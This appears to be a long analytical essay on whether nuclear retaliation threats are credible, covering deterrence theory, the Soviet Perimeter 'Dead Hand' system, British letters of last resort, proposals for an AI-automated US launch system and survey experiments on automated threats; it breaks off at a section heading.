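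Suppose a state gains 10 if its threat deters an attack and loses 100 if it has to carry the threat out, and the threat has a 1 per cent chance of failing. On average the state gains 8.9 by making the threat (0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100), compared with nothing if it makes none. On Gauthier's 1984 view, if the threat fails, the state should carry it out, provided that the situation is the one it foresaw and making the threat still seems to have been worth the risk. A leader who meant to reconsider at that point could not have made the threat sincerely, and so could not have benefited from it.

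In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, David Lewis (1984) rejected the inference because forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different actions. He saw nothing inconsistent in approving of the first and condemning the second, though he thought it sad that forming the intention, which was right, might cause the retaliation, which was wrong. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour objected that Gauthier's calculation makes sense only if the state has committed itself in advance, so that it is certain to carry out the threat.

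Ten years later, in *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) largely gave up his defence of nuclear threats. He compared threats with promises, using the example of a farmer who promises to help with his neighbour's harvest if the neighbour first helps with his. Keeping the promise is a burden when the time comes, but the farmer is still better off than if he had never made it and had harvested alone. A farmer who carries out a failed threat, however, is worse off than if he had never made it. He also learns from the failure that making the threat was a mistake, however sensible it looked beforehand.

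Gauthier thought it could be rational to carry out some threats as part of a wider policy. A firm that always retaliates when competitors cut their prices may lose money on one occasion but gain from the policy overall. He made an exception for what he called an apocalyptic threat, one that would bring utter disaster on whoever carried it out. No earlier benefits could make up for that, so a rational person could not sincerely make such a threat.

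Whether nuclear retaliation counts as apocalyptic in this sense depends on what the victim still has to lose. If an attack destroyed only missile silos, a president who retaliated would risk the cities still standing. If the cities had already been destroyed, retaliation would add much less to the country's losses, and Gauthier's argument against it would be weaker. Kavka's moral reasons would apply in both cases. On grounds of self-interest, the threat to retaliate is therefore hardest to believe when the attack is limited.

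### What a president would know after an attack

Kavka and Gauthier considered a leader who knows that retaliation would be useless. Lewis thought no real leader could know this, and called the paradox "completely bogus" as an account of actual nuclear deterrence. After a large attack, the president would know that there had been many explosions and roughly where some of them were, but not how powerful they had been, which way the fallout was blowing, how many weapons the enemy had kept back, or whether he still had a country to protect. A counterattack might destroy the enemy's remaining weapons or help stop the war, but it might also achieve nothing or provoke another attack that the country could have avoided.

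Lewis concluded that retaliating might well be the right decision, and that officers would then be right to obey. He also thought that deterrence did not require an intention to take useless revenge. A counterattack meant only to do some good would still be terrible for the enemy, who could not be sure that an angry president would stop there. The enemy also knew from published articles that the Pentagon had plans for "massive attack options", whether or not any president meant to use them.

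This is a better description of the decision than Kavka's, though the ignorance Lewis describes could also lead a president to wait. Lewis's confidence that deterrence is easy has less support. He argued that the much smaller American arsenal of the late 1940s had deterred Stalin, but nobody knows whether Stalin would otherwise have attacked. Lewis gives good reasons to think that an adversary could not rule out retaliation, but how much that matters depends on how likely retaliation must seem to deter an attack.

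### The retaliation threshold

The simple inequality G > p × C, in which C was the damage from retaliation, assumes that a state loses nothing by staying at peace. In a crisis this may be false, because a state that holds back may be attacked. A fuller version uses L for the damage and gives C a new meaning:

- **G** is what the attacker gains if nobody retaliates.
- **L** is what it loses overall if the victim retaliates.
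- **C** is what it expects to lose by not attacking.
- **p** is the chance of retaliation, as the attacker sees it.

If it attacks, it expects (1 − p) × G − p × L. If it holds back, it expects −C. Attacking therefore pays when

(1 − p)G − pL > −C

which rearranges to

p < (G + C) / (G + L)

If G = 1 and L = 99, the denominator is 100, so each extra unit of C raises the threshold by one percentage point.

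| Expected loss from not attacking (C) | Attack pays if the perceived chance of retaliation is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 49 | 50% |
| 99 | 100% |

When C is zero, an adversary who is 95 per cent sure that nobody would retaliate should still hold back, because a 5 per cent chance of retaliation is five times the threshold. Doubts about the threat therefore do little harm to deterrence. When C is 49, the same adversary should attack, and so should one who puts the chance of retaliation at 45 per cent. When C is 99, even certain retaliation gives him no reason to hold back, because he expects to lose as much by waiting.

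The threshold also depends on how many weapons would survive a first strike. If the attacker could destroy enough weapons to reduce L to 19, a C of only 9 would put the threshold at 50 per cent (10 ÷ 20).

These numbers are only illustrations, and a frightened leader may not calculate expected losses. But the formula explains how Lewis can be right that deterrence is easy in ordinary times, while strategists worry about doubtful threats in a crisis.

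### Fear of being struck first

C rises mainly because of fear that the other side is about to attack. Suppose the harm to a state from an enemy first strike would be 140, which is more than the harm from retaliation because the enemy would be using all its weapons. If the state's leader thinks there is a 7 per cent chance of such a strike, C is 9.8 and the threshold is about 11 per cent. At 35 per cent, C is 49 and the threshold is 50 per cent. This assumes that attacking first would remove all danger except retaliation.

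Each side's fear of attack can also give the other side a reason to fear attack. The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could reason their way into a war neither wanted. His example was an armed householder who meets an armed burglar downstairs. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

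The paper became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. In Schelling's model, each side scores 1 if nobody attacks, 0.5 if it makes a surprise attack, −0.5 if it suffers one, and 0 if both attack together. Each side also has a fixed chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or by accident, and both sides know these chances. With these scores, a side should hold back as long as the other's chance of such an attack is below 50 per cent. If the chance is higher, attacking is the better choice, and the other side, knowing this, attacks too.

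Schelling wanted to show how two sides' fears could multiply each other, but this did not happen when he assumed calculating players. If each side had a 20 per cent chance of attacking senselessly, both chose peace, and thinking about each other's fears did not change that. They attacked only when at least one of the two chances passed the limit, and then both attacked at once. He got the spiral by assuming instead that people shoot out of nervousness. The burglar sees that the householder is nervous and becomes more nervous himself, which frightens the householder further, and the chance of a shot rises each time.

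Real leaders probably fall between these two models. They calculate, but they also become frightened, and they do not know each other's chances of attacking by mistake. That uncertainty matters because Schelling's calculating players stay calm only while both can see that the risk is below the limit.

A state can therefore gain by making itself less able to attack by surprise. Schelling even suggested that a state should sometimes pay to improve its enemy's warning system. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, includes other passages from the book. In one, Schelling credits the physicist Leo Szilard with the idea that a state might want to give foreign spies immunity, since they may be the only people who can convince the enemy that their host is not preparing an attack. In another, he argues that a threat of massive destruction deters only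 if it comes with an implicit promise not to attack an enemy who complies. In the formula, the threat keeps p high and the promise keeps C low.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

A state can try to make its threat believable by changing what its leader will do or what the adversary thinks the leader will do. In a 1997 article, the political scientist James Fearon divided the methods into tying hands and sinking costs.

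A leader ties his hands by making it worse for himself to back down later. Suppose he would lose 20 by abandoning an ally and 30 by fighting for it, so he would rather abandon it. If he publicly promises to fight, and breaking that promise would lose him another 15, then abandoning the ally would lose him 35 and he would rather fight. The extra 15 is an audience cost, the harm a leader suffers with voters, colleagues or allies for going back on a public threat.

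Sinking costs means spending something that the leader can't get back whatever happens, for instance by mobilising troops. Suppose that persuading an adversary to leave an ally alone is worth 50 to a state that cares a great deal about the ally, and 5 to a state that cares little. If mobilising costs 10, only the state that cares a great deal has a reason to mobilise, so an adversary who sees the mobilisation can infer that the state is serious.

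Tying hands changes what the leader will do and, if the adversary notices, what the adversary expects. A sunk cost changes only what the adversary expects, unless the money buys something useful in a war, such as submarines that can survive a first strike. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but they also run a greater risk of war.

Neither method makes the threat to retaliate after a full-scale attack much more believable. A president whose cities have been destroyed will not worry about the next election, and a mobilisation he paid for last month gives him no new reason to fire. These methods suit threats over smaller stakes, such as defending an ally, but researchers are sceptical of some of those threats too. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports that nuclear weapons seem to deter major nuclear attacks on a state's own territory,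 but cites work by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found that threats to use them for offensive purposes are rarely believable.

The most complete way for a leader to commit himself to retaliating is to remove his choice not to. The standard example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, and if the other driver sees this, the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. One commenter on the LessWrong post adds that it helps to do this first, since a driver who throws out his wheel second only guarantees a crash.

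American presidents once gave senior officers advance authority to launch nuclear weapons, which made retaliation less dependent on the president. But such an arrangement deters only an adversary who knows or suspects that it exists. If it is kept secret, it raises the chance of both retaliation and an unauthorised launch without making the threat more believable. It also leaves the decision with a person, who may hesitate for the same reasons as the president, whereas a machine that fired automatically would not.

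### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling's answer was to threaten a risk of war rather than a deliberate decision to start one, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". A leader who says he will start a nuclear war over a distant ally is hard to believe, because he would be choosing his own country's destruction. He can more believably put his forces on alert or send ships into a blockade, where an accident or a frightened officer might start a war nobody chose. This can deter an adversary who doubts that the leader would choose nuclear war, as long as the adversary believes that events might get out of control if he carries on.

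A small risk can be enough to deter. With G = 1, L = 99 and C = 0, an adversary who faces a 2 per cent chance of nuclear war if he carries on expects to lose 1 (0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 99), so he does better to stop. However, both sides run the risk, and it accumulates over repeated crises. With a 2 per cent chance of war in each of ten crises, the chance that at least one would end in war is about 18 per cent.

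A human override could weaken a threat that relies on the risk of accidental war, because adversaries would fear that risk less if they believed someone like Stanislav Petrov would always catch a false alarm. But nobody can be sure of that in advance, and a small remaining risk may be enough to deter them.

The Soviet submarine B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo. This raised the chance of a nuclear explosion, but it could not deter the Americans from harassing the submarine, because they did not know about the torpedo. For the threat to work, the Soviet Union would have had to tell them about it.

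Creating a risk of accidental war can also weaken deterrence by raising C. Suppose an adversary thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of retaliation and C is 29. The threshold is 30 per cent, so he is deterred. The other side then puts its missiles on higher alert. He now thinks there is a 45 per cent chance of retaliation, but he is also more afraid of a mistaken launch against him, and C rises to 49. The threshold is now 50 per cent, so attacking is the better choice for him even though the threat to retaliate has become more believable.

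### Roger Fisher's volunteer

In March 1981 Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor known for his work on negotiation, published a proposal in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to make it harder for the president to launch nuclear weapons. Farber (2017) reposted the passage to a mailing list as *Roger Fisher in The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, March 1981*. In it, Fisher wrote that he wanted to deal with "distancing", by which he meant that a president could discuss a nuclear war without having to think about any particular person dying.

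Fisher's proposal, as Wellerstein quotes it, would put the launch code in a small capsule next to the heart of a volunteer, who would accompany the president everywhere and carry a butcher knife. To get the code, the president would have to kill the volunteer with his own hands. "Blood on the White House carpet," Fisher wrote. "It's reality brought home." When he suggested this to friends in the Pentagon, they were appalled. They said that having to kill someone would distort the president's judgement, and that "he might never push the button".

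Fisher would have answered that jargon and distance already distort the president's judgement, and that having to use the knife would correct it. Whoever is right, deterrence depends on whether the president would retaliate after a real attack and on what an adversary would expect him to do. The objection is serious if "never" includes retaliation after a real attack.

The proposal would probably discourage a first strike more than retaliation. A president considering a first strike usually has time to reflect, and nobody has attacked his country yet. After an attack on his cities, he may be angry enough to kill the man carrying the code. Nobody has tested this, and some presidents might refuse in both cases. The proposal would interfere most with launch under attack, because a president with six to ten minutes to decide would have to use some of that time to kill the man and retrieve the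 capsule. The state would also need another way to obtain the code if the first missile killed both men.

Unlike Healey's private doubts, the scheme would be public, so an adversary would also lower his estimate of the chance of retaliation, perhaps from 90 per cent to 40. If C is 49, the chance needed to deter him is 50 per cent, so attacking is worthwhile and Fisher's friends are right. But the adversary might also conclude that this president is much less likely to attack him first. If that reduced C to 9, the threshold would fall to 10 per cent, and a 40 per cent chance of retaliation would be more than enough to deter him. The case for the proposal therefore depends on whether it reduces adversaries' fear of a first strike enough to outweigh their lower expectation of retaliation.

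Wellerstein also describes a proposal that Owen Chamberlain, a Nobel-winning physicist, made in a letter in the mid-1980s. Each superpower's 200 most important political and military figures would send a family member, perhaps a grandchild, to live in the other country. Chamberlain admitted that it was a gimmick, but it would avoid part of the credibility problem, because leaders who attacked would be killing members of their own families whether or not anyone retaliated. If they counted that loss as H, the threshold would fall to (G + C − H) / (G + L), and once H was greater than G + C, they would have no reason to attack even if they expected no retaliation. But the victim's leaders would also have relatives in the attacking country, so they would find it even harder to retaliate.

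## Automatic launch as a way to make threats believable

A leader who might not retaliate after a nuclear attack could have a machine do it instead. An automatic launch system, once switched on, can fire nuclear weapons without a further human decision. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) traces the idea to February 1950, when Leo Szilard described on American radio a set of hydrogen bombs that could cover the world in radioactive dust. He suggested that a country close to defeat might halt an invasion by threatening to set them off. Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) depicted a Soviet machine of this kind, and about twenty years later the Soviet Union put a less extreme system into service.

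### What a machine adds to a threat

An adversary may doubt a threat because the person who has to carry it out could decide, when the time comes, that doing so is pointless, suicidal or wrong. Unless a computer is programmed to take these objections into account, they won't affect whether it launches. An adversary who knows that a computer controls the launch can therefore no longer hope that someone will refuse to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz treat this as an extreme form of tying hands, and quote the political scientist Dan Reiter: "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

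People still have to build an automatic launch system, switch it on and leave it on. A leader who would be reluctant to retaliate has the same reasons to be reluctant to activate a system that would retaliate for him, and he also has to worry that it might malfunction. He could switch it off at the last moment, unless he had deliberately made that impossible. The adversary has to guess whether the system is on and whether the leader would leave it on.

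Suppose an adversary thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a president would order retaliation. A machine that was certain to fire would raise this to 100 per cent. But suppose the adversary also thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the machine exists and works, a 50 per cent chance that the president would switch it on, and an 80 per cent chance that he would then leave it on. The chance of facing an active machine is then 32 per cent (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8). In the other 68 per cent of cases the president decides, so the total chance of retaliation is about 59 per cent (0.32 + 0.68 × 0.4), and the machine has added 19 points instead of 60. Even this estimate is too high, because a president who leaves the machine off is probably more reluctant to retaliate than the average president.

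An off switch matters less if an automatic launch system is meant to retaliate for an attack that kills the leadership, because the people who might have used the switch would be dead. It matters much more if a leader uses the system to threaten first use, because he will still be alive when the adversary defies him and can change his mind.

### How Perimeter worked

In the late 1970s Soviet leaders began to fear "decapitation", an attack that would kill them before they could order retaliation, according to a Daily Kos interview (2009) with David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote a history of the arms race. They responded with a system called Perimeter, better known as Dead Hand. Valery Yarynich, a colonel who specialised in military communications, had the job of making it work, and it went on combat duty in 1985, according to Hoffman's obituary of him in West Hawaii Today (2012).

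Two accounts describe most of what is publicly known about how it operated: Thompson's article, for which he interviewed Yarynich, and Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, which first revealed the system. Put together, they give these steps:

1. In a crisis, a senior official switches the system on. In Blair's account, the general staff does this by sending a radio station near Moscow a "fail deadly" message, which contains part of the codes that normally prevent lower ranks from launching.
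2. Seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
3. If the sensors find one, the system checks whether it can still communicate with the general staff. If it can, and no more signs of attack appear for a period that Thompson puts at between 15 minutes and an hour, it shuts down, because somebody is presumably alive to give orders.
4. If the line is dead, authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker. Thompson writes that this might be a minister sent there during the crisis, or a 25-year-old junior officer.
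5. If that person decides to launch, command rockets take off from hardened silos or mobile launchers. They carry radio transmitters and fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the order to fire.
6. The missiles that have survived the attack launch themselves, without any action by their crews.

The Soviet Union tested the radio link on 13 November 1984. A mock war room in Leningrad activated the radio station, which sent a launch order to a rocket at a test site. The rocket relayed the order from space to a second missile, which left its silo and flew towards the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked the two missiles, fired 40 minutes apart, and took them for an ordinary test. Years later, Russians who had designed and operated the system told Blair what had happened, and American officials confirmed key details.

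Perimeter bypassed the missile crews, who are the largest group in a launch chain and the hardest to monitor in a war, but it still depended on the official who switched it on and the people in the bunker. Hoffman writes of "a handful of duty officers", and the public accounts do not say how many of them had to agree. Suppose there were three, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of refusing. The chance of retaliation would be about 97 per cent if any one of them could launch alone, but about 34 per cent if all three had to agree.

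The bunker officers would also have had far more information than Stanislav Petrov, who had only a satellite alarm. An officer in the Perimeter bunker would have had evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and heard nothing from Moscow, so he would have had little reason to suspect a faulty sensor. If he held back, he would most likely be refusing to retaliate for a real attack, a choice neither Petrov nor Arkhipov faced. Thompson suggested to Yarynich that any trained soldier in that position would follow the checklist. Yarynich, who had spent thirty years in the missile forces and the general staff, replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

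### Whether a fully automatic version existed

Former Soviet officials disagree about whether the last step needed a person. In a December 1992 conversation recorded in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Colonel General*, Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said that a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would set off the command rockets and that nobody needed to push a button. When his interviewer asked about earthquakes, he said the system was off in peacetime.

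Nine months later Viktor Surikov, who had helped to run a missile research institute, told the same interviewer a different story. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a collection of interviews for the Pentagon, reports his claim that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger and that two senior officials had approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, who became chief of the general staff in September 1984, then rejected it on Korobushin's advice. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that another general, Andrian Danilevich, also said the Soviets had stopped developing automatic systems because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Several other interviewees said that the automatic trigger had been deployed for use in crises.

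Yarynich's account fits most of this testimony. He told Thompson that before 1985 the Soviets had designed several systems that could retaliate with no human involvement, and that the high command rejected all of them. That left Perimeter, which relied on a person for the final step. Korobushin may have been describing a design he had advised against. He was explaining to an American why a plan to target the Soviet leadership would have been futile, so he had a reason to make the system sound as automatic as possible. If Yarynich is right, Perimeter, the best-known example of automatic launch, was not fully automatic.

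Perimeter also could not launch missiles destroyed on the ground. Viktor Yesin, a retired missile general quoted on the blog Russian Defense Policy, said that the system still works and that Russia has improved it, but that by the time it operated, Russia could launch only the missiles left after the enemy's first strike.

### Why the Soviet Union kept it secret

A deterrent cannot deter an adversary who has never heard of it, a point *Dr. Strangelove* makes as a joke. Yarynich told Hoffman that keeping Perimeter secret was "utter stupidity". George Shultz, the US secretary of state for most of the 1980s, told Thompson that he had never heard of it, and neither had the Soviet Union's chief arms negotiator. So in 1985 Perimeter made Soviet retaliation after a decapitating attack more likely without changing how likely Washington thought it was.

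In an NPR interview republished by KPBS (2009), Thompson gave three explanations for why the Soviets kept the system secret. The first two were that the Soviet military was secretive about everything, and that the Americans might have found a way to disable or trick the system if they had known about it. The third was that the Soviets had built it to restrain themselves. By the end of 1983 the United States was deploying accurate missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and the first explosions. A leader who was sure that his country could strike back even after his death had less reason to fire on a doubtful warning.

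Perimeter might make a leader more willing to wait when a warning arrives. Suppose he considers an unanswered attack and a war begun by mistake equally bad, and assigns each a harm of 100. He thinks the warning is 60 per cent likely to be real. If he launches at once, there is a 40 per cent chance that he has started a war by mistake, so the expected harm is 40. If he waits, and there is only a 20 per cent chance that his country could still retaliate after a real attack, the expected harm is 48 (0.6 × 0.8 × 100), so he should launch. If Perimeter raises the chance of retaliation to 90 per cent, the expected harm of waiting falls to 6, and he should wait. This holds even if the adversary doesn't know about the system.

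This explanation comes mainly from Yarynich and from Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, and it flatters the people who built the system. Korobushin gave some reason to doubt it when he said in an interview that Soviet planning assumed launch under attack. Radar would confirm the attack about 14 minutes before the first impact, and an order from Moscow would take 13 seconds to reach every launch site, so the leaders could deliberate for more than ten minutes and still fire in time. Surikov went further and said the basic Soviet posture was to strike first in a crisis, because knowledgeable leaders did not trust their forces to survive an attack and respond. This testimony also counts against Pavel Podvig's view that the leadership would have waited for explosions in 1983, though the missile forces' readiness to fire early doesn't establish what Andropov would have ordered.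 Perimeter may have made waiting more attractive, but there is no good evidence that it replaced plans to fire early.

Secrecy also made the system hard to believe in once someone revealed it. The Independent reported that when Blair published his account in 1993, other specialists thought it unlikely but by no means impossible. When Thompson told James Woolsey, a former CIA director, about the system in 2009, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that."

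Russian officials have since been more willing to mention the system. On 31 July 2025, while trading insults online with Donald Trump, who was pressing Russia to accept a ceasefire in Ukraine, former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev wrote that Trump should remember how dangerous the fabled "Dead Hand" could be. The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move to "appropriate regions", in case the remarks were more than words. He did not say whether the submarines were nuclear-armed or only nuclear-powered.

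Medvedev had no authority to activate Perimeter, and he didn't claim that anyone had activated it. His post reminded Americans that the system existed, which *Wired* had already reported. American missile submarines can strike Russia from their normal patrol areas, so Trump's order probably added little to US capabilities. The exchange provides almost no evidence about whether a Dead Hand frightens an adversary into backing down, but it does show that an American president may respond to a mention of one with a nuclear signal of his own.

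### Advance delegation and sealed letters

The United States prepared for the loss of its leaders by relying on more people instead of more machinery. Blair wrote that the advance authority presidents gave to senior officers applied in much the same circumstances that would trigger Perimeter, namely lost contact with the national leadership and signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. From 1961 to 1990 the Air Force also kept a command aircraft called Looking Glass in the air around the clock, with a crew able to order a launch if the ground command centres were destroyed. The United States had its own command rockets and sensors for detecting nuclear explosions, but Thompson reports that it never joined them into one system, because it feared accidents.

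Delegation makes retaliation less dependent on one person, but it also gives more people the power to start a war. Suppose ten commanders each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of wrongly concluding that they are authorised to launch. The chance that at least one does so over 30 years is about 26 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for a single commander. Perimeter reduced this danger by giving the bunker officers no authority until the sensors had detected an explosion and the line to Moscow had failed.

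The Americans told the Soviets about the airborne command post, and Thompson counts this as a success because it let the aircraft serve as a deterrent. But when an interviewer asked Korobushin why Soviet officers had thought an American attack was imminent in the early 1980s, he listed flying command posts among the reasons, alongside new Minuteman missiles. He believed the command posts used a recording of the president's voice to activate launch commands. Aircraft that could order retaliation after Washington was destroyed could also be part of a plan to start a war and survive the Soviet response. Publicizing the aircraft may have made Soviet officers think retaliation was more likely, but it may also have made them more afraid of being attacked first.

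Britain's arrangement involves much less machinery. Each of its four missile submarines carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister in a safe. The prime minister can reportedly instruct the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use his own judgement, or to place the submarine under an ally's command. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that before deciding that Britain is gone, a commander checks, among other things, whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. This check is similar to Perimeter's test for a dead line.

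The letters let the prime minister decide in peacetime, without a ten-minute deadline. A submarine the enemy can't find doesn't need to fire quickly, so false warnings are much less dangerous. But the letters don't commit the prime minister to retaliating, because he or she can write an order not to and tell nobody. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office, so a prime minister with Denis Healey's private doubts could bluff for a whole term without being found out.

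An adversary must guess what the prime minister's letter says and whether the commander would obey it. If the adversary sees a 50 per cent chance that the letter orders retaliation and an 80 per cent chance that the commander would obey, the threat is 40 per cent credible. That is ample in quiet times, when a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter, but it might not be in a severe crisis. The prime minister cannot strengthen the threat by publishing the letter, because the adversary would know that another letter could replace it.

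### The case for an American Dead Hand

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, proposed that the United States consider automating its response to an attack. Their article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, begins with the age of the American command system, much of which engineers designed when Soviet missiles would have come from deep inside Soviet territory and left time to react.

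Lowther and McGiffin argue that the time available to respond to a nuclear attack is disappearing. In Schwartz and Horowitz's summary of their reasons, hypersonic missiles, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones all shorten the interval between warning and impact. An attack might cripple the command system before the president could respond, or rush him into a bad decision, and an adversary who expected this might be tempted to strike. Lowther and McGiffin concluded that the United States may need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" (quoted in Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025, *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of their paper). The system would detect an attack and direct the response according to decisions made in advance.

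An American "dead hand" meant to beat a shrinking deadline would differ from the Soviet one, Perimeter. Perimeter waited for explosions, so it didn't need to be fast. The American system would have to act on warnings, which are much easier to get wrong. If such a system had controlled launches in 1983, the Serpukhov-15 computer's top-grade alert of five missiles might have triggered it. A slower American system that waited for explosions would avoid that problem, but it would no longer address the shortage of time, except by ensuring that retaliation could follow if the president was dead.

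Most objections to automatic launch concern malfunctions. Schwartz and Horowitz, who do not advocate automation, review them. Faulty flight-control software caused fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, and in 2010 automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but the destruction of a city could not be reversed. Software that learns from examples would also have almost no data on real nuclear attacks. The Soviet computer program VRYAN, which estimated the risk of an American first strike, ran on selective data that confirmed what Soviet officials already feared, and it contributed to the war scare of 1983. People may also trust a machine's conclusions too readily, even when they can overrule it.

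An automatic launch system that hackers could disable might also invite the attack it was meant to deter. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran war games with officers, officials and academics, some of whom were told they could exploit a weakness in the opponent's nuclear command system. Many of them used it. Schwartz and Horowitz report that in one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with this advantage launched a nuclear attack.

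Jessica Cox and Heather Williams think artificial intelligence could improve early warning, but they still want a person to make every decision to use nuclear weapons. Their reason is as much moral as technical, since they think humans should be accountable for something so destructive.

The benefit must also justify the risk. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States is 0.2 per cent a year, and an automatic system would cut it by a quarter, to 0.15 per cent. If the system has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of launching by mistake, it adds twice as much danger as it removes. Switching it on only in a crisis would shorten the period of risk, but that is when false signs of attack are most likely to look real. Under James Winnefeld's proposal, the president could give a delayed launch order and cancel it later. This addresses the same shortage of time but leaves the decision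 with the president.

### Three experiments on automated threats

No state has openly used an automatic launch system to threaten another, so there is no record of how often such threats work. Schwartz and Horowitz tried to measure the effect with survey experiments in Britain, and published their predictions in advance. Their main predictions were that people would think an automated threat more likely to be carried out and would be more willing to give in to it. They also expected people to fear accidents more, feel more threatened by Russia, and support military spending more and nuclear disarmament less.

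Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, and Vladimir Putin is still in power. Estonia belongs to NATO, so Britain has promised to help defend it. Putin warns publicly that Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at military or civilian targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

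In one version, Putin would make the final decision, and British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order to his military. In the other, Putin has announced that the response is fully automated. If Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft, an artificial intelligence system will launch a nuclear weapon without a final decision from Putin. The agencies confirm that he has given the order and that the system is on.

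The first study, in September 2023, recruited 800 British citizens. On average, those who read the automated version put the chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crossed Putin's red line 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read the other version. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing it (20 per cent, compared with 10.9 per cent). Between 42 and 47 per cent of people in the two groups still supported crossing it. The researchers suspect this was partly because some people thought Putin was bluffing.

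The earlier version of the paper reports that all 800 participants had first read a vaguer warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons, and that 54 per cent had supported crossing the line. After an explicit nuclear threat of either kind, support fell to 45 per cent. Much of the effect of Putin's automated threat therefore came from the fact that it was nuclear, rather than from the automation.

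For the second study, in February 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz recruited about 1,060 citizens and removed the sentences stating who would make the final decision, since a real system might include an override. In October 2024 they gave the same wording to 117 members of Parliament. Because there were so few MPs, each read both versions, in random order.

| Effect of automating the threat | 800 citizens | About 1,060 citizens | 117 MPs |
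|---|---|---|---|
| Expected nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Significantly higher | No significant difference (about 39% in both versions) |
| Willingness to cross the line | Significantly lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Expected accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Significantly higher | No significant difference |

Respondents in both public samples found the automated threat more credible, but only those in the first were clearly more willing to back down. The difference in the second sample was in the expected direction but too imprecise to count as evidence. The MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat, although they did not think Russia was any more likely to carry it out.

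Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain about a machine they could not bargain with and so preferred the safer course, or that they expected voters to forgive them more easily for retreating from something so unusual. Either is possible, but the first explanation works only if the MPs disliked uncertainty itself. For somebody who simply weighs expected gains and losses, being sure that the chance is 39 per cent and making guesses that range widely around 39 per cent should lead to the same choice. The gap of 9 points among 117 MPs also amounts to only about ten people, each of whom had just compared the two versions directly. The researchers cite evidence that such comparisons seldom distort results, but the finding needs repeating before anybody relies on it.

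Automation had fewer drawbacks for the threatening state than the researchers had predicted. In the first study, it did not significantly raise participants' sense of threat from Russia, their support for military spending or their opposition to nuclear disarmament, possibly because any explicit nuclear threat had already pushed those answers close to their limits. Fear of accidents did rise, at least among the public. An adversary who thinks a machine might fire by mistake has another reason to back down, as in Schelling's concept of a "threat that leaves something to chance."

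### What a confirmed system leaves out

In the experiments' scenario, intelligence agencies assured participants that the machine was on, which a real government would struggle to establish. Real agencies watched a full test of Perimeter's radio link in 1984 without recognising it, and a decade later experts still doubted that the system existed. An agency that found such a machine would still have to learn whether it was active that day and whether Putin had a secret way to stop it.

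Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge the problem and leave it to later research. They suggest that a state could make its claim more believable by demonstrating the system, announcing it publicly so that its leader would be embarrassed to back down, or telling the other government in private. They also argue that the claim needs only to seem possible. That is reasonable, but doubt would probably shrink the effect. If people thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the machine was on, and the effect shrank in proportion, the 12.3-point effect in the first study would fall to about 4 points. An announcement that sounded like a bluff might even make the rest of the threat less believable.

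A demonstration convincing enough to remove doubts about an automatic launch system could also reveal how to defeat it. This was reportedly one of the Soviet Union's good reasons for staying silent about its system, and it is an even stronger reason for a machine that runs on software.

The scenario also tests a threat of first use made to protect a conquest, so it provides little evidence about retaliation for a nuclear attack, which was Perimeter's purpose. Most people already find a threat to retaliate for a large nuclear attack fairly believable, so automation can add less credibility to it. The participants were also only targets of the threat, and none had to decide, as Putin would, whether to let a computer start a nuclear war based on a radar reading.

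The researchers also did not report whether anyone wanted to attack first. A government that feared an accidental launch might back down, but it might also try to destroy the machine before it could fire. With the gain of 1 and loss of 99 used earlier for the retaliation threshold, adding 12 percentage points of credibility would not improve deterrence if the machine also made waiting seem 12 units more dangerous.

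## Legal duties and promised rewards for refusing to launch

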